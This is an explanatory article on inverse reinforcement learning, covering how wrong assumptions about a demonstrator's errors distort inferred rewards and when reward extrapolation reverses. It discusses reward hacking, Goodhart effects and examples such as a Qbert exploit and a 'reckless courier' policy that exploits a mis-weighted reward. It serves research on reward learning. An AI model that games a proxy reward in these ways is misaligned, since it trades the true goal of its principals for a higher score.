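# Misspecified demonstrator noise models and the reliability of reward extrapolation

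## How a reward is learned from imperfect demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program observes a demonstrator performing a task and infers a reward, which is a numerical score for what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The program then looks for behaviour of its own that earns a high score. The demonstrator may be a person or another program. Few demonstrators perform perfectly, so the program needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how they err. If the noise model differs from the process that produced the data, it is misspecified, and the inferred reward will usually be somewhat wrong too.

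How much the error in the inferred reward matters depends on how the reward is used. A rough reward may be good enough for copying a competent demonstrator. Reward extrapolation needs a more accurate one, because it uses the inferred reward to find behaviour better than any the demonstrator showed, where there are no demonstrations to correct a mistake. Optimisation may then raise the true return, or it may produce a reversal, in which raising the inferred reward lowers the true return.

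### States, policies and returns

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which unfolds in steps. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a policy, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the demonstrator produced.

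The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R(s₀) + γ R(s₁) + γ² R(s₂) + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. The return of a policy is the average return over the trajectories it generates, and the true return is the one computed with the reward the demonstrator cares about. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

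Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for a policy with a high return. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the opposite problem of extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that the problem is badly underdetermined, because many rewards can make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's.

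### Why justifying the demonstrator does not surpass the demonstrator

Suppose a learner looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal and finds one. No other behaviour scores higher under that reward, so the learner has no reason to deviate from the demonstrations. If it does deviate, any increase in true return is due to luck.

A common family of methods trains the learner to match the demonstrator's average feature counts, where features are properties of the state such as minutes spent on a motorway or the number of left turns. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a learner that matches the counts has the same average return as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) state this as a guarantee for their method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee is useful if the aim is to do no worse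 than the demonstrator, but it also means that the learner can't do better.

Suppose a driver with three routes home takes the motorway on 70 of 100 trips, the ring road on 26 and the town centre on 4. A learner that treats every choice as optimal must infer that the three routes are equally good, since she took all of them. A learner that allows for error can infer that the motorway is best and that the other 30 trips were mistakes. It can then recommend the motorway for every trip, even though the driver did not always take it. The two learners differ only in their noise model, which is also the only source of risk, because the 100 trips don't prove that the 30 were mistakes.

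### Boltzmann rationality

The most common noise model for actions is Boltzmann rationality. The demonstrator picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a number β, the inverse temperature:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all available actions b.

If the motorway has a value of 3, the ring road 2 and the town centre 0, and β is 1, the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. They add up to 28.5, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, which are close to the driver's record. She would take the motorway 95% of the time if β were 3, and each route equally often if β were 0. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes β as interpolating between completely random choice and deterministic optimal choice.

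The learner uses the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. Under this model, mistakes that lose more value are rarer. The ratio of two choice probabilities depends only on β times the difference in value, so 70 trips against 26 imply a difference of ln(70/26)/β, or about 0.99/β. The data determine only the product of β and the values, so doubling β and halving every value would predict the same trips.

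*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula by assuming that a person chooses well but imperfectly, so that her average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount. Many distributions over her choices fit that description. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with maximum entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions about her, and the size of the shortfall determines β. In the example, the driver's average value is 2.64 and the best is 3, and this shortfall of 0.36 corresponds to β = 1.

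The derivation is sound, but it justifies the formula only for a modeller who knows the size of the error and nothing about its pattern, and errors often have a pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats Boltzmann rationality as a model of an inability to optimise the true reward, not in itself as a model of learning or exploration. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls for richer models of bounded rationality.

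Two standard methods rest on the Boltzmann assumption. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir use the formula above as the likelihood of each observed action, with β representing confidence in the expert, and combine it with a prior to get a probability distribution over rewards. They show that the policy that performs best on average over this distribution is the optimal policy for its mean reward. Their tests on randomly generated tasks used two simulated experts, one that had stopped learning a little early and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The formula describes neither expert exactly, yet the method recovered rewards and policies better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. So reward learning can work with a misspecified noise model, at least when the expert is nearly optimal.

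Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. An action-level model instead assumes that the demonstrator chooses step by step. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. The path-level model gives each path a probability of one third, while the action-level model gives one half to the path that branches off alone and one quarter to each of the others. Two learners that both assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator could therefore infer different rewards from the same data if they apply the assumption at different levels.

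The model was fitted to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, its most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance on average, against 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. These figures measure how well the model predicts drivers, not whether its reward would lead to better driving. The guarantee of equal performance doesn't settle that either, because it covers only the randomised policy that matches the demonstrator's feature counts. A policy that simply maximises the inferred reward may perform better or worse than the demonstrator.

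### The Bradley-Terry model of comparisons

Much reward learning uses comparisons in place of actions, or alongside them. A judge looks at two items and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If clip A has a total reward of 5 and clip B a total of 3.5, the difference is 1.5 and the judge picks A with probability 0.82. The probability is 0.95 for a difference of 3 and 0.5 for a difference of zero. These values come from the Boltzmann formula with two options and β absorbed into the scale of the reward. A link function turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference, and choosing the logistic one is an assumption about how judges err.

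*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the Bradley-Terry model to trajectories. People watched two short clips of an agent and chose the one they preferred, and the learner fitted a neural network so that the summed predicted reward of each clip explained their choices. The paper compares the result to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Ties counted as half a vote for each clip, and the fit left out pairs that the judge could not compare. The sum has no discount factor, so the model assumes judges don't care when in a clip something good happens. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes Bradley-Terry on summed segment rewards as the common choice in preference-based reinforcement learning.

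### T-REX: extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

The best-known early demonstration of reward extrapolation is T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), an algorithm that Brown, Goo and colleagues presented in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). T-REX learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, rather than one that justifies the demonstrations, all of which may be poor.

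The input is a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best. A neural network predicts a reward for each state, and the predicted return of a trajectory is the sum over its states. For each pair, the algorithm computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-ranked trajectory is better, and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over pairs. If the network gives the worse trajectory a total of 2 and the better one a total of 3, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, the loss is 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere would be enough if the reward only had to justify the demonstrations, but here its loss is 0.69 on every pair, which is higher than the loss of any reward that orders the pair correctly.

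Twelve trajectories yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on images. T-REX therefore compares short snippets of the trajectories, and each snippet inherits the rank of the run it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because fifty good steps can occur in a bad run. Brown and colleagues accept these errors because the snippets provide thousands of training pairs. Fitting the reward network uses neither the demonstrator's actions nor any interaction with the environment. Finally, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a new policy to maximise the learned reward.

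The experiments used three robots simulated in MuJoCo, which had to move forward as fast as possible, and eight Atari games. The demonstrators were copies of PPO agents saved at intervals during training on the true reward, so early copies performed worse than later ones. For the robots, the demonstrations were grouped into overlapping sets, called stages, drawn only from the worst runs. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the first stage held the worst 9 runs and the third held the worst 24. The reward for the robots was the average of five networks' outputs plus a standard penalty for using too much force. That penalty alone did not make the robots walk. For the games, the score and number of lives were hidden from the network because it could otherwise have learned to read the score off the screen.

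The table below compares the best demonstration in each set with the policy T-REX produced, using distance travelled for the robots and game score for Atari.

| Task | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, stage 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 |
| HalfCheetah, stage 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 |
| Hopper, stage 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 |
| Hopper, stage 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 |
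| Hopper, stage 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 |
| Ant, stage 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 |
| Ant, stage 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in 14 of the 16 rows. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the policy learned from the worst nine runs came close to the 15.94 that PPO reached with the true reward. Two baseline imitation methods mostly scored near or below the average demonstration. The Atari figures slightly overstate the method's performance because they are the best of three training runs, while the robot figures are averages over five.

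In a follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), Brown, Goo and Niekum distinguish two kinds of success. A policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its true return exceeds the average of the demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if it exceeds the highest. The table uses the second, stricter standard. The paper also introduces D-REX, which makes its own rankings by adding noise to a policy copied from the demonstrations.

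The two failures were large. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the stage 2 policy covered less than a seventh of the distance of the best demonstration, and on Hero it scored zero. To see why, Brown and colleagues compared predicted with true returns on trajectories outside the training set, including some far better than any demonstration. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, predicted returns kept rising with true returns. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. The relation was weaker on Ant and Hero. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear win or loss, and the policy improved on the demonstrator only slightly.

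In the odd case of Qbert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the policy scored forty times as much as the best demonstration. PPO had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. A high true score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward was right.

In another test, human novices supplied demonstrations for five Atari games, and the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best human demonstration on Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It fell short on Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, scoring 0 on the latter against a human best of 2,600. Both games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while pursuing several objectives.

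These results established that extrapolation can work. They are a weaker test of noise models, because the rankings in the table came from the true returns and were free of error for whole runs. Separate tests used corrupted rankings and rankings taken from the order of training. The Bradley-Terry formula served only as a convenient loss, since nobody in these experiments chose between trajectories with logistic probability. The demonstrators were also unusual. Each set of demonstrations came from a single agent improving at the task, a series that a person with a fixed bad habit would not provide. Because the agent was improving, whatever separated its bad runs from its less bad ones had a fair chance of also separating good runs from better ones.

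### What more data does under a wrong model

All the methods above fit a reward by maximum likelihood or something close to it, choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. More data brings the estimate closer to the true reward if the noise model is right and the candidate rewards can be distinguished from the data. With a wrong noise model, the estimate still converges, but to a different reward.

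The reasoning is short, and a lecture from Stanford's introductory statistics course, *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), sets it out. Let g be the distribution that really produced the data and f(x | θ) the distribution that the model assigns for parameters θ. With enough data, the average log-likelihood approaches its expected value under g, and that value splits in two:

E[log f(X | θ)] = E[log g(X)] − KL(g ‖ f)

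KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected value under g of log(g/f). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The first term on the right does not involve θ, so maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence, and the estimate converges to the member of the model family closest to g. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) is the standard reference for the technical conditions. Statisticians call the limit the pseudo-true value, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) stresses that it is the actual target of the fitting procedure when the model is wrong.

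"Closest" here means closest at predicting the data, which doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is accurate. In the three-route example, suppose the motorway saves 20 minutes compared with the town centre and the ring road saves 10. The learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 whose reward is some weight θ for every ten minutes saved. Under this model, the best-fitting θ makes the predicted average saving equal the observed average.

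A driver who wants to get home quickly might use the motorway on 70% of trips, the ring road on 10% and the town centre on 20%. She saves 15 minutes on average, and the fit gives θ = 0.83. The fitted model predicts shares of 62%, 27% and 12%, which will stay wrong however many trips the learner observes. The sign of θ is still right, so maximising the inferred reward means taking the motorway every day.

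A second driver wants the same thing but keeps missing the motorway exit and ending up in the town centre. He takes the motorway on 40% of trips, the ring road on 10% and the town centre on 50%, for an average saving of 9 minutes. A driver choosing at random would save 10. The model can only fit an average below 10 with a negative weight, and it estimates θ = −0.15. Optimising that reward means driving through the town centre every day and saving nothing, which is worse than the driver's own average. Even a million more trips like these would only make the estimate more precise, still at about −0.15.

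## Setting the test: when an inferred reward still ranks better behaviour higher

The driver who kept missing his exit left the learner with a reward that was wrong about every route. Most errors are less complete. The inferred reward ranks some pairs of policies correctly and others wrongly, and the damage depends on which pairs the optimiser meets. Three tests of an inferred reward are in common use, and they differ in the comparisons they cover:

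- The demonstration test: the inferred reward puts the demonstrations in the right order.
- The ordering test: it puts all policies in the right order.
- The optimum test: it has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

Only the demonstration test is easy to run in practice, because it needs a ranking of the demonstrations and not the true reward itself.

A reward that passes the ordering test also passes the optimum test, since the best policies are the top of the order. It also passes the demonstration test, provided each demonstration is scored by the average return of the policy that produced it. This condition is needed because the return of a single run depends partly on luck. Suppose an action leads to a prize or to nothing with equal chance. A reward of 2 for the prize and 0 for nothing gives every policy the same average return as a reward of 1 for either outcome, but only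 the first reward ranks a winning run above a losing one.

No other implication holds. In the earlier example of the three routes home, suppose the true values are 3 for the motorway, 2 for the ring road and 0 for the town centre. If the learner infers 3, 0 and 2, the motorway is still best, so the inferred reward passes the optimum test. It fails the ordering test because it ranks the town centre above the ring road, and it also fails the demonstration test if the demonstrations include both of those routes.

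Passing the optimum test is enough only if the optimiser reaches the optimum. A learner that starts on the ring road and switches to the town centre raises its inferred return from 0 to 2 while its true return falls from 2 to 0. If training stops there, the result is a reversal, even though the inferred reward has the right optimum.

### Changes to a reward that are harmless

Some differences between the inferred and the true reward don't change how policies rank. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number and keeps the order the same, so it doesn't matter that choice data determine only the product of β and the values. The sign does matter, because a negative multiplier reverses the order.

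Potential-based shaping is also harmless. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a run passes through states with potentials of 4, 10 and 20 before it ends, where the potential is 0. The three steps add 5, 8 and −20, and their discounted sum is 5 + 7.2 − 16.2 = −4. A run through potentials of 4, 1 and 2 also adds −4. In the discounted sum, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains. Since the policy doesn't affect the starting state, every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

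Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for a given environment and discount factor, two rewards order all policies identically if and only if they differ only by some combination of positive rescaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward, as in the prize example. The optimum test permits many more changes, because a reward passes it if the same actions remain the best in every state, however much the values of the other actions change.

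Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how runs rank if they all last equally long. If a run can end early, a positive constant rewards survival and a negative one rewards finishing quickly. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine this constant, because it adds the same amount to both clips.

### A reward that passes on the demonstrations and then reverses

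Suppose the true reward for a courier is a − b, where a is the number of deliveries and b is the number of complaints. The learner infers a − 0.2b, perhaps because the judge who ranked the demonstrations noticed only one complaint in five. The table shows the returns of three demonstrations and two new policies.

| Policy | Deliveries, complaints | Inferred return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
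| Demonstration 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Demonstration 2 | 2, 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Demonstration 3 | 3, 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Careful courier | 6, 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Reckless courier | 8, 8 | 6.4 | 0 |

The inferred reward ranks the demonstrations correctly and scores both new policies above all of them. But it scores the reckless courier higher than the careful one, although the reckless courier's true return is lower than the worst demonstration's.

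The demonstrations could not have revealed the problem. Complaints are half of deliveries in every demonstration, so a reward of a − wb gives a return of (1 − w/2)a and orders the demonstrations correctly for any w below 2, including negative values, which would reward complaints. Ranking the careful courier above the reckless one requires w to exceed 0.4, but the demonstrations give no reason to prefer w = 0.5 to w = 0.2.

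The two rewards also look similar by a common measure, the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. For (1, −1) and (1, −0.2) the cosine is 0.83, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The angle is 34 degrees, so if changes in deliveries and complaints were equally likely in every direction, 19% of the changes that raise the inferred return would lower the true one.

An optimiser doesn't pick changes at random, however. As long as the courier can deliver more without many more complaints, optimisation raises both the inferred and the true return. The reversal begins when the only way left to raise the inferred return is to accept more than one extra complaint per extra delivery. The reckless courier makes two more deliveries than the careful one and gets five more complaints. A policy that mixes the two equally has an inferred return of 5.9 and a true return of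 1.5. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true return commonly rises and then falls as the inferred one is optimised. If the reckless policy were not available, optimising the same inferred reward would lead to the best courier. Whether a reversal occurs therefore depends on the available policies as well as the angle.

Similar failures occur with learned rewards. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), learned rewards predicted preferences between held-out pairs about as accurately as between training pairs. But policies trained on these rewards earned far lower true returns than policies trained on the true reward, and poor policy training was not the cause. Held-out pairs extend the demonstration test to new examples, but they may have the same gaps as the training pairs if both come from the same source.

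### Why the ordering test is too strict

One possible test is that the inferred reward never ranks the worse of two policies higher. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite ways. It proves that if policies may randomise their actions, two unhackable rewards must order all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. A cosine of 0.999 is therefore not enough if the remaining difference changes the order of any policies.

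This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. In the courier example, policies with equal return lie on a straight line in the plane of deliveries and complaints. The two rewards give lines with different slopes, so the two lines through any policy cross there. Between them lies a wedge of policies that have a higher return than that policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. As long as the available policies fill any region of the plane, however small, some of them lie in such a wedge. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because they also fill a region.

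When the list of policies is finite, a reward can be wrong in more ways without reversing the ranking of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that omits the kitchen creates ties but no reversals. A reward that counts only the attic creates a reversal, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true return 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (true return 2).

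Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. A reversal may be tiny or involve policies that the optimiser never visits. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating any policy trained on one before using it.

Skalse and Abate supplement the yes-or-no ordering test with a distance between rewards. They remove differences due to shaping and to moving reward between outcomes, scale both rewards to the same size, and then measure how far apart they are. Without the scaling, R and 100R would be far apart despite ordering all policies identically, and 0.01R and −0.01R would be close together despite ordering them oppositely. They define loss as the true return given up by moving from one policy to another that the inferred reward rates at least as high, as a share of the range in true return between the best and worst policies.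 They prove that the distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. They use the ordering test and this distance to work out which errors in a noise model are harmless.

If the inferred reward will be optimised, the most relevant comparisons are between policies along the path that training takes. The reward still favours better behaviour if each rise in inferred return along that path comes with a rise in true return. The demonstration test covers only the start of the path, and the optimum test covers only the end. The ordering test covers the whole path and many policies that training will never reach.

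### A guarantee of beating the demonstrator

A learner can beat the demonstrator without passing any of these tests. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues give a condition under which it must do so. They write the inferred reward as a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s), with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The true reward is the inferred reward plus an error ε(s) in each state. Let E be the largest absolute error in any state, and let Φ(π) be the discounted feature counts of policy π. The optimal policy under the true reward is π*, the learned policy is π̂, and J denotes true return. The learned policy beats the average demonstration if

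J(π*) − J(demonstrations) > max |Φ(π*) − Φ(π̂)| + 2E / (1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, or how far the demonstrations' return falls below the best possible return. The first term on the right is the feature-count gap, the largest difference in any one feature's count between the optimal policy and the learned one.

The proof bounds the learned policy's shortfall from the optimum by the right-hand side. The true return of any policy is its inferred return, w · Φ(π), plus the discounted sum of the errors in the states it visits. The difference in true return between π* and π̂ therefore has two parts. The difference in inferred return is at most the feature-count gap, because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Each policy's discounted sum of errors lies between −E/(1 − γ) and E/(1 − γ), since 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so the two sums differ by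 at most 2E/(1 − γ). If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by more than these two bounds combined, the learned policy must be closer to the optimum than the demonstrator. The last line of the published proof has a minus sign where there should be a plus, but the theorem is stated correctly. The same argument works with the best demonstration in place of the average.

The condition can be very demanding. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second term alone is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. A shortfall of 2 is modest in a task where the reward can be 1 at every step, since returns go up to 100. But if the only true reward is a single point for reaching a goal, returns lie between 0 and 1, and no demonstrator can fall short by 2. With a discount factor of 0.999, the second term rises to 20. E is also the largest error in any state, including states that no demonstration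 visited, where the data do not limit the error.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the courier example shows. Suppose γ is 0.9, the figures in the table are discounted counts, and each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step. The absolute values of the inferred weights add up to 1.2, so both rewards must first be divided by 1.2. The error can then reach 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, in a single state, which makes the second term 13.3. The demonstrations have an average true return of 1 and the best possible is 3, so the shortfall is 1.7 after rescaling. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee, and the learner does choose the reckless courier. But if the reckless policy is removed, the learner finds the best available courier even though the required shortfall is still 13.3.

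The theorem also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and the inferred reward is one tenth of it. Both rank all policies identically, yet the error can be as large as 0.9. With γ at 0.99, the condition then requires a shortfall above 180, although no return can exceed 100. Rescaling the inferred reward would fix this, but choosing the factor requires knowing the true scale, which can't be determined from choice data. Potential shaping is equally harmless but also counts as error. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, face the same difficulty when they specify how far each demonstrator may fall short of optimal. They require all rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all states and actions, and note that on any other scale the permitted shortfalls must change in proportion.

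Another problem is that the feature-count gap measures the distance between the learned policy and the true optimum, so assuming it is small assumes much of what the theorem is meant to establish. Brown and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning can make the gap small if the learner recovers the reward perfectly. With an imperfect reward, even a perfect optimiser may leave a large gap, as in the courier example, where it is five complaints before rescaling.

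A small change to the proof removes this term. If the learned policy is optimal for the inferred reward, its inferred return is at least as high as that of π*, so the difference in inferred return can be dropped. The condition still depends on E, but now requires only a shortfall above 2E/(1 − γ). If the optimiser stops short, the extra term is the gap between the learned policy's inferred return and the highest possible inferred return, which a researcher can at least try to estimate without knowing the true optimum.

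Kim and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees better performance, not recovery of the rewards under which the right policy is optimal. They also construct cases in which a reward fitted to rankings fails the optimum test even though some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal. Under the fitted reward, the truly optimal policy scores below the highest-scoring policy by a fixed amount.

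### How rankings narrow the possible rewards

The guarantee requires a small error, and Brown and colleagues argue that rankings achieve this better than optimal demonstrations alone. Their first proposition uses a choice between three actions, much like the three routes. A reward of 1 for the motorway and 0 for both other routes makes the expert's choice optimal, but it rates the ring road and the town centre as equal. If roadworks close the motorway, a learner with this reward has no basis for choosing between the other two. A ranking of all three routes rules out this reward because it places one of those two above the other.

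Their second proposition generalises the point. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features. If policy π₁ is at least as good as π₂, then w · (Φ(π₁) − Φ(π₂)) ≥ 0, which confines the weights w to one side of a plane through the origin. Knowing the optimal policy gives one such constraint for each other policy. A full ranking adds one for every remaining pair, so the set of possible weights can only shrink or stay the same.

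A third result estimates how fast the set shrinks. If each randomly chosen comparison rules out half of the remaining wrong rewards, k comparisons leave 1/2ᵏ of the original number. Seven comparisons would then eliminate 99% of the wrong rewards, and ten 99.9%. The derivation assumes that the comparisons are random, that the wrong rewards are spread evenly over them, and that very few rewards fit every true ranking. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible in practice, and use D-REX's automatic rankings as a substitute.

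Comparisons from a single demonstrator may be far less informative than random ones. In the courier example, the three demonstrations give three comparisons, but complaints and deliveries rise in the same ratio each time, so all three impose the same constraint. That constraint leaves a 180-degree range of possible directions for the weights. A single comparison between the careful and the reckless courier would cut the range to 42 degrees and exclude the inferred reward of a − 0.2b. Ranking trajectories also produces many redundant pairs. T-REX gets 66 pairs from twelve ranked trajectories, but the 11 between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55.

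These results also assume that every ranking is correct. A wrong ranking imposed as a hard constraint excludes the true reward, and no number of correct rankings can restore it. A noise model avoids this by making a reward that contradicts a ranking less probable instead of impossible. The size of the reduction depends on the probability the model assigns to that kind of error.

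## Modelling the demonstrator's action errors as Boltzmann noise

Boltzmann rationality almost always misdescribes the demonstrator in some respect. People get tired, form habits and attend more closely to some choices than to others, and a formula with a single inverse temperature β leaves all of this out. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard noise models. They work out how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward fails the ordering test or the optimum test.

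They treat a noise model as a function f that turns a reward into a policy. The demonstrator's real process is another function, g. If the true reward is R, the learner observes the policy g(R) and settles on a reward R̂ for which its own model predicts exactly that policy:

f(R̂) = g(R)

The noise model tolerates the demonstrator if every R̂ that solves this equation passes the chosen test, whatever R is. The definition also requires that the model pass the test when it is correct and that it be able to produce every policy the demonstrator might follow.

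Most of the results come from one lemma. If a noise model passes the test when it correctly describes the demonstrator, it tolerates exactly those demonstrators who behave as the model would predict for some other reward that also passes the test. The table shows Skalse and Abate's results for the three most common noise models.

| The learner assumes | Demonstrators for whom it passes the ordering test | Demonstrators for whom it passes the optimum test |
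|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Boltzmann-rational, with any β that is the same in every state | Anyone who takes every action sometimes and the optimal actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | The same model, with any entropy weight that is the same in every state | No simple description |
| Perfect optimality | None | Only those who take every optimal action and no others |

### Which errors a Boltzmann learner tolerates

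If the learner may assign any reward to any step, a Boltzmann model can reproduce every policy that gives each action a positive probability. For any such policy, there is a set of action values that gives those probabilities and a reward that produces those values. The learner therefore fits the observed frequencies exactly, and in each state it rates highest the action the demonstrator took most often. It passes the optimum test if and only if those actions are optimal.

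This result doesn't depend on the rest of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a driver's best route is the motorway and her worst is through the town centre, but she takes the motorway on 40% of trips, the town centre on 35% and the ring road on 25%. A Boltzmann-rational driver with her values would take the ring road more often than the town centre, but the learner still recommends the motorway.

With two actions in a single state, the inferred difference in value is ln(p / (1 − p)) / β, where p is the share of choices in which the demonstrator picked the better action. The table gives this difference for two demonstrators.

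| Assumed β | Better action 70% of the time | Better action 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.69 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.04 |

Varying the assumed β over positive values changes the size of the difference but not its sign, so the learner is always right about the first demonstrator and always wrong about the second. A negative β would correct the second case, but the choices alone don't justify using one, because a demonstrator who usually picks what she values and one who usually picks what she doesn't value can produce identical data.

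The ordering test is much stricter. The demonstrator must be Boltzmann-rational, though her β may be any positive number. If the true β is 3 and the learner assumes 1, it infers a reward three times too large, which is a harmless rescaling. The true β may also depend on the reward as a whole. For example, a driver may be more careful on days when everything about the trip matters more. But β can't vary from state to state, because that would stretch some differences in value more than others.

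A wrong constant β is harmless only if the learner can rescale the reward. Suppose a demonstrator with a β of 5 values two features at 1 and 0.5, and each feature matters in a separate choice. A learner that assumes a β of 1 would infer values of 5 and 2.5. If its designer caps every weight at 1, it infers 1 for both, and the difference between them is lost.

The optimum test is stricter than necessary when two routes are equally good. Unless the demonstrator uses them equally often, the learner infers that only one is optimal and fails the test, even though the route it recommends is still one of the best.

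### Why the optimality assumption tolerates no errors

A learner that assumes perfect optimality infers that every action the demonstrator takes in a state is optimal there and that all others are worse. It ignores how often she takes each action.

The set of observed actions can't determine the full order of policies, even when the demonstrator is perfect. With three routes, there are only seven possible sets of optimal routes, but rewards can order the policies, including those that mix routes, in infinitely many ways. The set does determine which policies are optimal, but any error in it changes that answer, because each possible set corresponds to a different answer.

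Some of these failures are harmless. If a demonstrator has two equally good routes and always takes the same one, the learner wrongly infers that the other is worse, but copying her loses no value. The failures do more damage when the demonstrator makes real mistakes. In the original example of the three routes home, this learner rates all three equally and may choose the town centre every day, for a value of 0, while the driver's own trips average 2.62.

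Skalse and Abate's result means that assuming optimality gives no guarantee by itself once the demonstrator errs. Practical algorithms that make this assumption may still do better, because they have ways of handling imperfect data.

### Maximum causal entropy

Under maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises her expected return plus a bonus for keeping her choices unpredictable:

E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)))]

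H is the entropy of her action probabilities in a state. It is zero if she always takes the same action and ln(n) if she chooses each of n actions with equal probability. The weight α sets how much unpredictability counts. Skalse and Abate justify this model in their longer paper by arguing that a person with limited ability may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several connections, because missing a connection would spoil the plan.

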